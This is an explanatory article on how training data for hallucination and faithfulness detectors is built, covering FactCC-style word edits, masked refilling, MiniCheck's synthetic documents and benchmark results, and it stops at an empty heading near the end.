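# Building training data for detectors of hallucination and unfaithful output in language models

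## What a faithfulness detector does and what it is trained on

Language models summarise documents, answer questions from retrieved web pages and report what a software tool returned. In each task the model works from a text, and sometimes its output contains statements that the text does not support. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, or unfaithful output. A faithfulness detector is a second model that reads the text the first model worked from (the source) and a statement from the output (the claim), and estimates whether the source supports the claim.

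Developers can also prompt a large language model, called an LLM judge, to do the checking, but this is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on training small detectors, counts 130 to 205 checks for one short biography, which contains 26 to 41 facts that must each be compared with five documents. On a test collection of 13,000 claims, GPT-4 cost $107 to run, while a detector with 770 million parameters cost 24 cents and came close to it in accuracy. Those are 2024 prices and models, but *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) still gives the expense of strong judges as the reason for training small detectors. A small detector has to learn the task from labelled examples, and labelled errors are hard to find.

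### The task and the training loss

Take a short news item as the source:

> The council voted 7-2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge. Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will take eight months and cost $4 million.

The source supports the claim "Work on the Elm Street bridge will cost $4 million", but only if the reader uses both sentences. The sentence about the vote names the bridge but gives no cost. The sentence about Ortiz gives the cost but refers only to "the work", which the reader can identify only from the sentence before it.

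In its general form, the detector takes a source x and a claim c and estimates the probability p that x supports c. A threshold turns p into a yes or no; *MiniCheck* uses 0.5. When a claim comes with several candidate documents, *MiniCheck* scores each one separately and keeps the highest score, which assumes that no claim needs evidence from more than one document.

The training set consists of N triples of source, claim and label, where the label y is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the detector's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss:

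L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any example. For a supported claim the loss is −log p, which is 0.11 when the detector outputs 0.9, 0.69 when it outputs 0.5, and 2.30 when it outputs 0.1 (natural logarithms). For an unsupported claim the loss is −log(1 − p), so it is 0.11 when the detector outputs 0.1 and 2.30 when it outputs 0.9. Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the loss than hesitant ones. The formula does not depend on how the detector arrives at p. Comparing the claim with the source lowers the loss, but so does relying on a phrase that happens to occur mostly in the unsupported claims. The training examples determine which of the two a detector learns.

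Five measures recur in the results. Here the unsupported claims are the ones to find:

- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported.
- Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either of them is low.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on unsupported claims and the recall on supported claims, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%.
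- AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly drawn unsupported one. It needs no threshold, and guessing scores 0.5.

Papers differ in which class they call positive. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls consistent summaries positive, whereas *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls hallucinations positive. Swapping the classes changes precision, recall and F1, but not balanced accuracy.

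### Support and truth

The correct label for the claim "The Elm Street bridge opened in 1931" is unsupported, even if the city archive confirms it, because the news item doesn't mention 1931. If the reporter miscounted and the vote was really 6-3, the claim "The council voted 7-2" is false, but the source still supports it. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, while factuality is agreement with the world. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how detection benchmarks differ, builds this distinction into its definitions.

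*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a real example of a true but unsupported detail. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and one model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was right, but the article never gave it. Raters judged summaries of 500 BBC articles, and for the best of the four systems they rated 26.9% of summaries faithful and another 7.8% unfaithful but true. An unsupported statement is not necessarily a bad one, since the journalists' own one-sentence introductions did no better: 76.9% contained something that the rest of the article did not support.

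Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag true additions. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating them where they make a better summary. Laban and colleagues count any addition as an inconsistency, arguing that summarizers that add material mostly get it wrong. That was a fair description in 2020, when a study found that over 90% of the best system's hallucinations were false. It is probably much less accurate now, since pretraining on large amounts of text had already raised the share of true additions in that study, and current models are trained on far more. A better reason for the strict rule is that the detector has only the source to go on, and it can't tell from the news item whether 1931 or 1941 is correct.

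Some unfaithful claims contradict the source, as "The work will take three months" does, while others, like the claim about 1931, merely lack support. Maynez and colleagues made a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. Their distinction is slightly different because an intrinsic hallucination need not contradict the source. One of their examples calls Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which garbles the article without contradicting it. Chen and colleagues, however, reserve "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the source. Most detectors put contradicted and merely unsupported claims in a single class. *MiniCheck* does so because contradictions are rare in its test data.

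### The inheritance from natural language inference

Faithfulness detection is related to an older task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). If the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, "entails" means the claim is supported, and the other two labels mean it is unsupported. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021), in *DocNLI*, trace the field to work by Ido Dagan and co-authors in 2005 and a series of annual competitions, followed by large datasets such as SNLI and MNLI. By the late 2010s there were hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs that seemed ready to use as training data for detectors.

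NLI models worked poorly when Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used five of them to choose among machine-written summaries of news articles. In their validation sample, 107 articles had both a correct and an incorrect summary among five candidates, and the summarizer's first choice for these articles was wrong 42.1% of the time. The best NLI model, built on the pretrained encoder BERT, reduced this to 28.0%, but two of the five increased it. On new test articles, another of the five, which had helped slightly on the validation sample, raised the error rate from 26% to 29%.

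In one example from Falke and colleagues, the source sentence reported that the home built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A generated summary said that "the home was built for inspection". This changes the meaning, but all five NLI models gave the summary at least a 96% probability of entailment. Nearly all of its words occur in the source, and Falke and colleagues point to the known tendency of NLI models to rely on word overlap, as well as the difference between NLI data and news text.

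Length was a further problem, because NLI premises are mostly single sentences and a source can run to pages. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) took a BERT model trained on MNLI and gave it whole articles as premises. The model reached 51.5% class-balanced accuracy, barely above guessing. Laban and colleagues illustrate the effect with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. An NLI model given both full texts assigned a 0.91 probability to entailment. When the same model compared one document sentence with one summary sentence at a time, its highest score for the last summary sentence was 0.04. The summary's overall score is the average of the best scores for its three sentences (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04), which is 0.67. A trained version of this method reached 74.4%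 balanced accuracy across six datasets, five points above earlier work.

Length cannot fully explain the later gain, though, because Falke and colleagues had already used the same scoring rule with little benefit. They took each summary sentence's highest score against any source sentence, then averaged those scores across the summary. Better underlying NLI models presumably explain part of the gain.

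Splitting the source can also make the rule reject a claim that the whole source supports. If the news item is split into its two sentences, neither one alone supports the claim about the bridge. *MiniCheck* describes a harder case from a broadcast transcript. One speaker reports that airlines regard both weather and labor problems as outside their control, and another answers that weather is understandable but labor is not. According to a generated summary, experts disagreed with the airlines on both. Catching the error requires reading the two speakers' statements together and checking weather and labor separately.

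Perhaps the clearest evidence that the data was at fault comes from the same paper, which compares two detectors built on the same 770-million-parameter model. The first was trained on all 163,000 examples of ANLI, an NLI dataset with paragraph-length premises, and had an average balanced accuracy of 61.4%. The second was trained on 21,000 of those examples plus 14,000 made specifically for checking claims against documents, and reached 74.7%. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) also judge conventional NLI datasets poorly suited to reasoning over documents and add their own synthetic data.

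### Why labelled errors are scarce

An alternative is to collect real outputs and pay people to label them. Falke and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.20 each per summary and found that agreement with expert labels levelled off at about nine workers, or $1.80 per summary. At that rate, each error found cost about $7 for a system that erred in 26% of its summaries and $22.50 for one that erred in 8%. Unsupported examples therefore cost more to find as models improve, while supported examples accumulate.

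Errors are common in some datasets. In the six that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%, depending on the summarizers, the articles and how strictly the annotators judged. But even where errors are common, someone has to read the source to find them. The sources in the dataset by Chen and colleagues average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluPeer* that the evidence needed to check a claim in a scientific peer review may be spread over the methods, tables and appendices of a technical paper.

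Skilled annotators add to the cost of labelling. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labelled model responses, employed annotators with bachelor's degrees at $25 an hour and assigned two to each response. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents for each of some 5,900 responses. The same paper used GPT-4o to label about 70,000 answers for $535, less than a cent each. This comparison does not account for how reliable GPT-4o's labels are.

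Three thousand dollars is not a large research budget, so cost alone would hardly explain why so much training data is artificial. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons for constructing errors. Natural errors are infrequent, occur unpredictably, vary from model to model and are expensive to annotate. The variation matters most for training, because a set labelled on one generation of models may not represent the next generation's mistakes well. Existing collections of real errors are also mostly test sets, as *MiniCheck* points out, so a developer who trains on them needs other data for testing.

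### Natural, elicited and constructed errors

Training sets therefore draw on three kinds of errors, distinguished by who or what wrote the text and under which conditions. Belikova and Rykov call them natural, semi-natural and synthetic; "elicited" and "constructed" are plainer words for the last two.

A natural error is one that a model makes during an ordinary task. When asked to summarise the news item, for example, a model might write that Maria Ortiz voted to close the bridge, attributing the council's vote to the engineer. *RAGTruth* consists of model responses to ordinary tasks, and annotators had to find the errors afterwards.

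An elicited error is also one the model makes itself, but under conditions someone has set up to make errors likely. For example, one could ask a model what the Elm Street work will cost without showing it the news item, then compare its answer with the item. Rykov and colleagues did this with questions written from Wikipedia passages, which they didn't show to the models answering them. Roughly a fifth of the answers contained no error, so elicited answers still need labelling.

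A constructed error is one that a developer introduces on purpose. The developer can use a program to change "$4 million" to "$9 million" in a supported claim, or prompt a language model to write a plausible falsehood. The developer knows what changed and where, so the example doesn't need to be labeled separately, as long as the change really did make the claim unsupported.

Some datasets don't fit neatly into one of these groups. Rykov and colleagues listed their own dataset as natural in 2025, since nobody had inserted the errors; a year later Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on it, classed it as semi-natural. Chen and colleagues call the errors in their dataset organic because they left the models' outputs untouched. But they kept only questions where one model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, so that annotators would find more errors in the same amount of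 time. About 35% of the resulting examples are hallucinated. The filter raised this figure considerably, so it should not be read as the rate at which those models err in ordinary use.

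## Unsupported examples made by substituting words

The easiest way to create an error is to take a sentence that the source supports and change a word in it. Kryściński and colleagues wrote a program that does this and used its output to train FactCC, a BERT-based detector for summaries. They chose the edits after reading summaries from several models. Most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, and wrongly negated statements were rarer. Summarizers in 2019 mostly copied or lightly reworded single sentences, so an article sentence with one wrong name was a reasonable imitation of a faulty summary.

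### The FactCC recipe

The program needs only a collection of unlabelled articles. For each article, it does the following:

1. It picks one sentence at random and stores it as a supported example, with the whole article as the source.
2. It translates the sentence into another language (French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and back into English. The result is a paraphrase, which it also stores as supported.
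3. It takes the supported examples and applies edits that should change their meaning: swapping a name, swapping a number or date, swapping a pronoun, or adding or removing a negation. Each altered sentence becomes an unsupported example.
4. It duplicates or deletes random words without changing the label, because summarizers produce such glitches too.

Replacement names and numbers come from the same article. People, places and institutions form one group, dates and all other numeric values form another, and the program swaps at random within a group. Here is what the edits could do to the second sentence of the Elm Street item, "Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will take eight months and cost $4 million":

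| Edit | Possible result | Label | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back-translation | According to engineer Maria Ortiz, the work will last eight months and cost $4 million. | supported | correct |
| Name swap | Engineer Elm Street said the work will take eight months and cost $4 million. | unsupported | nonsense |
| Number or date swap | Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will take Tuesday and cost $4 million. | unsupported | nonsense |
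| Pronoun swap | (none) | (none) | no pronoun to swap |
| Negation | Engineer Maria Ortiz said the work will not take eight months and cost $4 million. | unsupported | correct |

Only the negation gives a useful unsupported example here. The name swap replaces the engineer's name with a street name because the item names no other person and the program doesn't separate people from places. The same problem occurs with full-length articles, and in one of the published examples "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A detector can reject such a sentence without looking at the article. Longer articles do contain more possible substitutes. If the item also mentioned a $9 million road budget, the number swap could produce "cost $9 million", a fluent and plausible error.

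Some edits produce a fluent sentence that is still true, so the "unsupported" label is wrong. Suppose the item later refers to the engineer as "Ortiz". Replacing "Maria Ortiz" with "Ortiz" still names the same person, but the recipe allows it because it requires only that the two entities be unique. Swapping in a council member's name also fails if that member said the same thing about the eight months. Negation fails on hedged statements. If the item said that the bridge may reopen in June, "the bridge may not reopen in June" would be compatible with it. Examples labeled as supported can also be wrong. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so a round trip through Chinese could turn "will take eight months" into "took eight months", and the program would still label the sentence as supported. The recipe has no step to catch any of these mistakes.

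The recipe also limits which errors appear in the training data. Since the replacements come from the article, they mix up things the article mentions and never add an invented detail, such as the bridge's opening in 1931. Every supported example restates a single sentence. "Work on the Elm Street bridge will cost $4 million" needs support from two sentences, so the program could never produce it as a supported example. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense. FactCC also failed on heavily reworded claims, especially those whose support lay in several distant parts of the article. The researchers also note that the edits do not adequately cover errors about time, or about what a pronoun or description refers to.

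The program produced 1,003,355 training examples at almost no cost, 50.2% of them unsupported. It also recorded where it made each edit, so the researchers could train a second version, FactCCX, to highlight the suspect words in the claim and the relevant passage in the article. Annotators who saw these highlights worked 21% faster and agreed with each other more often.

### Masking words and letting a model refill them

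A language model can supply the substitute words. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) uses BART, a model pretrained to restore damaged text. The method removes some words from a correct summary or translation and has BART fill the gaps. For example, "The work will take eight months and cost $4 million" becomes "The work will take ___ and cost ___", which BART might fill in as "The work will take two years and cost $10 million". BART's replacements are usually fluent, but they are often wrong because it doesn't have the source as input. The share of words removed varies randomly from sentence to sentence, between 0 and 40% for summaries and between 0 and 60% for translations.

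A program labels the words by comparing the new sentence with the old one. It uses edit distance to find the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the old sentence into the new one, then marks each new or replaced word as hallucinated and the rest as faithful. The detector therefore learns from a label on every word instead of one for the whole sentence.

This comparison can mislabel words in two ways. If BART writes "last" where the original had "take", the program marks "last" as hallucinated although the meaning hasn't changed. If BART changes "The council did not discuss the cost" to "The council did discuss the cost", the program marks every word as faithful because each one also occurs in the original. Zhou and colleagues concede that edit distance cannot guarantee correct labels, but they found the labels good enough for training.

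The errors are roughly the reverse of FactCC's. Refilling easily produces invented dates, places and amounts. Because BART isn't given the source, it mixes up two things in the source only by chance, for example by crediting Ortiz with the council's vote.

Zhou and colleagues tested their detector on real outputs that people had marked word by word. On summaries of BBC articles by four systems, its F1 for hallucinated words was between 0.55 and 0.66. Flagging every word would score between 0.55 and 0.69, because annotators had marked 38% to 53% of the words in these summaries as hallucinated. Looking up each word and its synonyms in the article did nearly as well as the detector. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the detector did worse because it could read only 512 tokens, which cut off the end of many articles. The detector had a larger advantage over flagging every word in translation.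 It scored 0.66 and 0.42 on the output of two Chinese-English systems, where flagging every word would score about 0.31 and 0.20.

Later versions of the method mask different parts of the text. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021) first generates ten paraphrases of the sentence and keeps the one that differs most from the original. It then masks whole branches of the sentence's grammatical tree, and BART fills them in without access to the source. Paraphrasing first keeps the supported words from being plain copies of the source, and masking by branch makes BART replace a complete phrase such as "eight months" instead of half of it.

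AlignScore, a detector from 2023, was trained partly on sentences in which some words had been masked and refilled. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), its training data comes from seven language tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and paraphrasing, all converted into pairs of a context and a claim. The synthetic part adds back-translated sentences as supported examples and the refilled sentences as unsupported ones. Because the refilled sentences were mixed with other data, its results don't show how much they contributed. AlignScore remains a common baseline, but *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports a sentence-level F1 of 0.595 for it on a 2026 collection of human-labelled outputs, against 0.691 for a prompted GPT-5-mini.

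HaDes, a dataset of about 11,000 examples made by altering words in Wikipedia passages, addresses the labelling mistakes by having crowdworkers judge whether each altered word is a hallucination, so a harmless synonym need not count as an error. The task is slightly different, since the detector gets no source to check the passage against. Human labels also can't make the errors more realistic. *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark of hallucinations in Chinese, argues that randomly altered words have a different distribution from the mistakes models make when they write freely.

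### How substituted errors compared with real ones

FactCC's results already pointed to this problem. Kryściński and colleagues tested it on 503 sentences from real summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, a news collection whose summaries stay close to the article's wording. It reached 72.65% balanced accuracy, about 21 points more than the MNLI-trained BERT model that had barely beaten guessing. (The 2019 preprint reported 74.15% for FactCC. The difference is probably due to a later correction of misaligned test examples, which Kryściński and colleagues mention in their code release.) On XSum, the BBC collection with heavily reworded one-sentence summaries, the MNLI model did better than FactCC, with 59.92% against 54.11%.

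Another of their tests suggests that the type of error wasn't the main reason for FactCC's lead on CNN/DailyMail. Much of the lead probably came from training on full news articles. In this test, the model is given a single article sentence as the source and has to score a correct claim above an incorrect one. FactCC got the order wrong in 30.0% of cases and the MNLI model in 32.1%, a gap of about two points, compared with 21 points on whole articles.

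Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, ran the most informative comparison from this period. For each of the two news collections, they used FactCC's edits to build a training set of about 50,000 examples. They also built sets of 40,000 examples by having a paraphrasing model rewrite reference summaries and keeping the model's tenth-best attempt at each, on the theory that low-ranked paraphrases contain more errors. On each set they trained three detectors from the same 110-million-parameter model. One judges the summary as a whole. The other two judge each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and reject the summary if any link is unsupported. They also trained the same three designs on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words.

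The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, as a range over the three detectors. For the constructed sets, training and test articles come from the same collection.

| Training data | Held-out constructed errors | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC's edits | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| 2,000 human-marked XSum summaries | not applicable | 56 (best) | 66–79 |

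The detectors found constructed errors almost perfectly, but this ability barely helped on XSum. During training, accuracy on held-out constructed examples stayed high while accuracy on real CNN/DailyMail summaries fluctuated sharply from one checkpoint to the next, so a developer with only constructed data couldn't have told which checkpoint to keep.

To find out why, Goyal and Durrett classified the errors by hand. In XSum summaries written by a version of BART, 60% of the errors added new material, which FactCC doesn't imitate because it swaps in words from the article. Errors were much rarer in CNN/DailyMail summaries, appearing in only 14% of the summaries in the validation set. Most of these errors came from compressing or merging sentences. For example, one summary placed two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in a hospital after a trip there. Every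 word of that phrase could come from the article, but the relation between them is wrong. FactCC's edits produced errors about who did what almost only by swapping pronouns.

Wrong labels, rather than unrealistic errors, could also explain the poor XSum scores. Goyal and Durrett applied the edits to reference summaries and treated the unedited summaries as supported. But Maynez and colleagues had found that about three quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain something the article doesn't support, so most of the "supported" examples were probably mislabelled. Mislabelling can't fully explain the scores, because the original FactCC was trained on sentences copied from CNN/DailyMail articles and did just as badly on XSum. Still, it makes the scores weaker evidence against word substitution itself.

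The human-marked data also has limits. The 79% came from a detector trained on marks on individual words, while the other two designs, trained with only one label per summary, reached 66% and 71%. Leaving the tested summarizer's output out of the training data made little difference, at least among systems trained on XSum. But the best XSum detector dropped to 56% on CNN/DailyMail, far below detectors trained on FactCC's edits. Training on real errors therefore transferred no better than training on constructed ones when the summaries were of a different kind.

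Some researchers stopped using constructed data after this. *FactGraph* (2022) cites the comparison as a reason to pool existing human annotations, which came to 9,567 examples after deduplication. Others tried to construct better errors.

### Edits guided by sentence meaning

Falsesum, which Prasetya Utama and co-authors published in 2022, replaces actions and their participants instead of single words. A program extracts these from the article and its reference summary and masks some of them in the summary. A language model then fills the gaps from a list of candidates. During training, the list includes the correct ones. To create an error, the program removes them, so the model has to fit something else from the article into a fluent sentence. Given "___ voted to close the Elm Street bridge" without "the council" as an option, it might write "Maria Ortiz voted to close the Elm Street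 bridge", a kind of confusion real summarizers produce. A control code can instead make the model invent material that isn't in the article. Falsesum can make both kinds of error, whereas FactCC and BART refilling each mostly make one.

AMRFact, by Haoyi Qiu and co-authors (2023), edits a diagram of the sentence's meaning. In this type of diagram, called an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), nodes stand for events and things, and labelled links show who acts, what is acted on, when, where and why. The program changes the diagram, for example by exchanging two roles, replacing an event with its opposite or turning "before" into "after", and a second model writes a new sentence from the result. This produces the errors of time and relation that FactCC's edits did not produce. AMRFact then filters out failed edits by dropping any new sentence that the original summary still entails, which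 would catch the swap from "Maria Ortiz" to "Ortiz", or that has drifted too far from the article.

Both methods start from a reference summary, so their supported examples can combine several article sentences. They also inherit any errors in that summary, which makes a collection like XSum unsuitable unless it is cleaned first. The tools add more noise, since a tool that analyzes a sentence incorrectly produces a garbled edit. The inserted errors are still local changes to a good summary, so it is hard to produce a summary that draws a wrong conclusion from accurately reported facts. An LLM asked to write errors freely is less constrained in this way.

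Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, built 45,000 examples for a detector of errors in Sinhala-to-English translations. They used name swaps, altered numbers, antonyms, exchanges of subject and object, and random rewriting by a translation model. They drew replacement names from a separate pool and matched them by type, which avoids mismatches like the coach called Bordeaux in FactCC. On held-out constructed errors, the detector's word-level F1 was 0.93 for antonyms and numbers, and 0.92 for names. It was lowest, at 0.80, for exchanges of subject and object, such as "The client contacted the manager" when the manager had contacted the client, where every word has a counterpart in the source and only the roles are wrong.

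Exchanges of this kind are also rare in the data. The program can make one only if a verb has both a subject and an object and neither is a pronoun. Only 895 of the 32,577 unsupported examples began with such an exchange. The old labelling problem also remains, since replacing "said" with "stated" in the randomly rewritten sentences counts as an error. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the detector's accuracy on natural translation errors.

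### Swapping the entity in the source

Another method is to change the source and leave the claim alone. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Faithfulness-QA*, making 99,094 question-answering examples from 174,640 questions in two existing datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. For each question, a program finds the answer in the accompanying passage, checks that it is a named entity, date or number, and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type. If the question is which engineer said the work would take eight months, the program might replace the engineer's name with "James Lin", which becomes the correct answer. Most rejections happened because the program could not recognise the answer as an entity.

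Ju and colleagues made the dataset to train question-answering models, not detectors. To answer correctly, a model must rely on the altered passage even if it has memorised the original fact. The dataset looks simple to convert into training data for detectors. With the altered passage as the source, the new answer would give a supported claim and the old answer an unsupported one. The old answer would often be true in the real world, so a detector could not do well by recalling facts. Ju and colleagues left all training for later work, so there is no evidence yet on how well the data serves either purpose.

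Anyone who converts it will have to deal with the references that the program leaves unchanged. The program replaces only exact matches of the name and does not resolve coreference, meaning it doesn't work out which other words refer to the same person. If the Elm Street item continued "Ortiz added that she expects delays", the altered passage would introduce James Lin and then mention Ortiz without explaining who she is. A careful reader might hesitate to call "Ortiz said the work will take eight months" unsupported by that passage, but the example would still be labeled unsupported.

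The published quality check doesn't show how common this is. All 200 examples it covered passed, but they all came from SQuAD, and the check tested only things such as whether the new name was present, the old one was gone and the length was reasonable. One of the three examples printed in the paper, taken from TriviaQA, gives "Sri Lanka" as the new answer to a question about the rufiyaa, while the passage beside it still names the Maldives. This may be an error only in the table, but if it is also in the data, a detector would learn to accept a claim that its source contradicts. Another example says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", which doesn't make the label wrong but does make the altered passage easy to recognise.

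## Unsupported examples made by cutting or replacing the evidence

Ju and colleagues altered the source by swapping one name for another. A developer can also remove the evidence and leave the claim unchanged. For example, deleting the second sentence of the Elm Street item leaves "Work on the Elm Street bridge will cost $4 million" unsupported. A detector could reject a coach called Bordeaux without reading the source, but it can't do that here because the claim is still fluent and often still true. It is hard to make sure that no support remains, because sources repeat information and a reader can often infer a missing detail from the rest.

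*MiniCheck* trained its small detectors partly on 14,000 examples of this type. Half came from a procedure that starts with a claim and generates documents for it, and half from one that starts with real news articles.

### From a claim to documents

The researchers collected about 400 claims from Wikipedia. Suppose one of them is "Work on the Elm Street bridge will take eight months and cost $4 million". The procedure then runs as follows:

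1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, the smallest statements it contains. Here these are that the work will take eight months and that it will cost $4 million.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the cost, these might be "The council set aside $5 million for the Elm Street work" and "Ortiz expects the work to leave $1 million of that money unspent". For the duration, one sentence could give a start date of 1 March and the other an end date of 1 November.
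3. GPT-4 writes a one-paragraph news article that covers all four sentences. The prompt forbids it to state conclusions, so the article never gives the figure of $4 million. This article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the article again with one sentence missing from its list. Without the sentence about unspent money, a reader knows the budget but not the cost.
5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into every possible combination, and the researchers pair the resulting claims with the articles.

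The labels follow from which sentence is missing:

| Claim | Full article | Article without the unspent money | Article without the end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work will take eight months. | supported | supported | unsupported |
| The work will cost $4 million. | supported | unsupported | supported |
| The work will take eight months and cost $4 million. | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

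Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support. Suppose GPT-4 had explained the cost with "The work will cost $500,000 a month" and "It will last eight months". The article would still support the cost without the second sentence, because it also gives the start and end dates. The researchers had GPT-4 check whether the remaining sentence of the pair, together with the claim's other facts, still implies the missing fact. They discarded the 53% of cut articles that still supported the claim, which would otherwise have been wrongly labeled as negatives.

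The check covers a few sentences instead of the finished article because GPT-4 judges short texts more accurately. So it can miss a detail that GPT-4 happened to mention elsewhere in the article.

Because the same claim occurs with both labels, a detector can infer little about the right label from the claim's wording. The balance isn't perfect, though. In the table above, the two-fact claim is unsupported in two articles out of three and the one-fact claims in only one out of three, so a detector could gain a little by labeling longer claims unsupported more often. Cut articles are also slightly shorter, with a median of 171 words against 182 for supporting ones. Deletion produces claims that lack support but never contradictions such as "The work will take three months", so the detector has to learn about contradictions from other data, here the 21,000 ANLI examples.

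### From a document to claims

Articles that GPT-4 writes may not resemble real ones, so the other procedure starts with about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words. The researchers divide each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words, which becomes the claim. The researchers assume that these summaries are accurate because the chunks are short.

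GPT-3.5 again splits the claim into facts and merges them into shorter claims. A program then deletes one sentence at a time from the chunk, and GPT-4 judges whether the shortened chunk still supports each fact. A claim counts as supported only if the chunk supports all its facts.

Take the original Elm Street item as the chunk, and a summary that contains two facts: that the council voted to close the bridge, and that work on it will cost $4 million. Deleting the sentence about Ortiz removes the support for the cost but not for the vote. Deleting the sentence about the vote removes the support for both, since "the work" no longer refers to anything the reader can identify. The procedure thus finds claims that need two sentences in ordinary text, without anyone having to plan them. (Lei and colleagues get multi-step claims by another route, from graphs of linked facts.)

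Finally, the researchers compare each claim with the other two chunks of its article, which cover the same events and sometimes also support the claim. In one published example, the claim is that delayed film releases could cost $500 million. The chunk it summarises gives separate estimates of $400 million and $100 million, which the reader must add up. Another chunk contains an estimate of $400 million to $600 million in losses, and GPT-4 accepted that as support too.

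| | Claim to document | Document to claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |
| Distinct claims | 2,004 | 1,392 |
| Distinct documents | 1,188 | 4,967 |
| Average document length | 189 words | 164 words |
| Share unsupported | 42% | 65% |
| Labels correct in a human check | 80% | 78% |

The last row is less reassuring than the rest. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each set without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. With so few examples, the true figure for the claim-to-document set could be from about 65% to 90%. But the individual annotators matched the settled labels only 85% and 88% of the time, so part of the problem is that the examples are debatable. In one example, the claim is that a woman lived with a man in Spean Bridge and later married him there, but the document mentions only that the couple lived in the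 town after the wedding.

### Results in 2024 and since

The test set was LLM-AggreFact, which then combined ten human-labelled datasets and excluded those with deliberately inserted errors. The 770-million-parameter *MiniCheck* model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much. AlignScore, trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%. Further training on just the 14,000 synthetic examples raised its score to 72.7%, which is good evidence that they contained useful information missing from the original training data.

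Either half of the data alone provides most of the benefit. The main model scored 72.7% without the claim-to-document examples, 71.5% without the document-to-claim examples, and 59.9% without either. It also seems to have learned to check several facts at once, because splitting the test claims into separate facts beforehand lowered its score to 73.3%.

It is less clear that the procedures need so many steps. The researchers tried two simpler methods. In one, GPT-4 wrote a supporting article and then altered it slightly. In the other, it made small edits to a summary sentence. Detectors trained on 7,000 of these examples did poorly, and the one trained on edited summaries scored below chance on claim-to-document examples. But the test examples in this comparison came from the full procedures, which gave an advantage to detectors trained on similar data.

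The 2024 averages aren't directly comparable with later ones because LLM-AggreFact's maintainers have since added *RAGTruth* as an eleventh dataset, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. They also list a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck, which Bespoke Labs trained on synthetic data from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports averages across the eleven datasets of 77.4% for this model, 77.6% for Qwen3-32B and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *InFi-Check* (2026) still describes *MiniCheck* as the state of the art among detectors that give a yes-or-no verdict.

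By 15 November 2026 the best published average had risen to 79.5%, for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, ahead of Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for their own commercial system, which combines three models. Its 95% confidence interval is 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the top systems means little. Nimble-v4-max and Clef each have 27 billion parameters. Their gain of about two points over the 7-billion-parameter detector may be due to size as much as to training data.

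### Support tables

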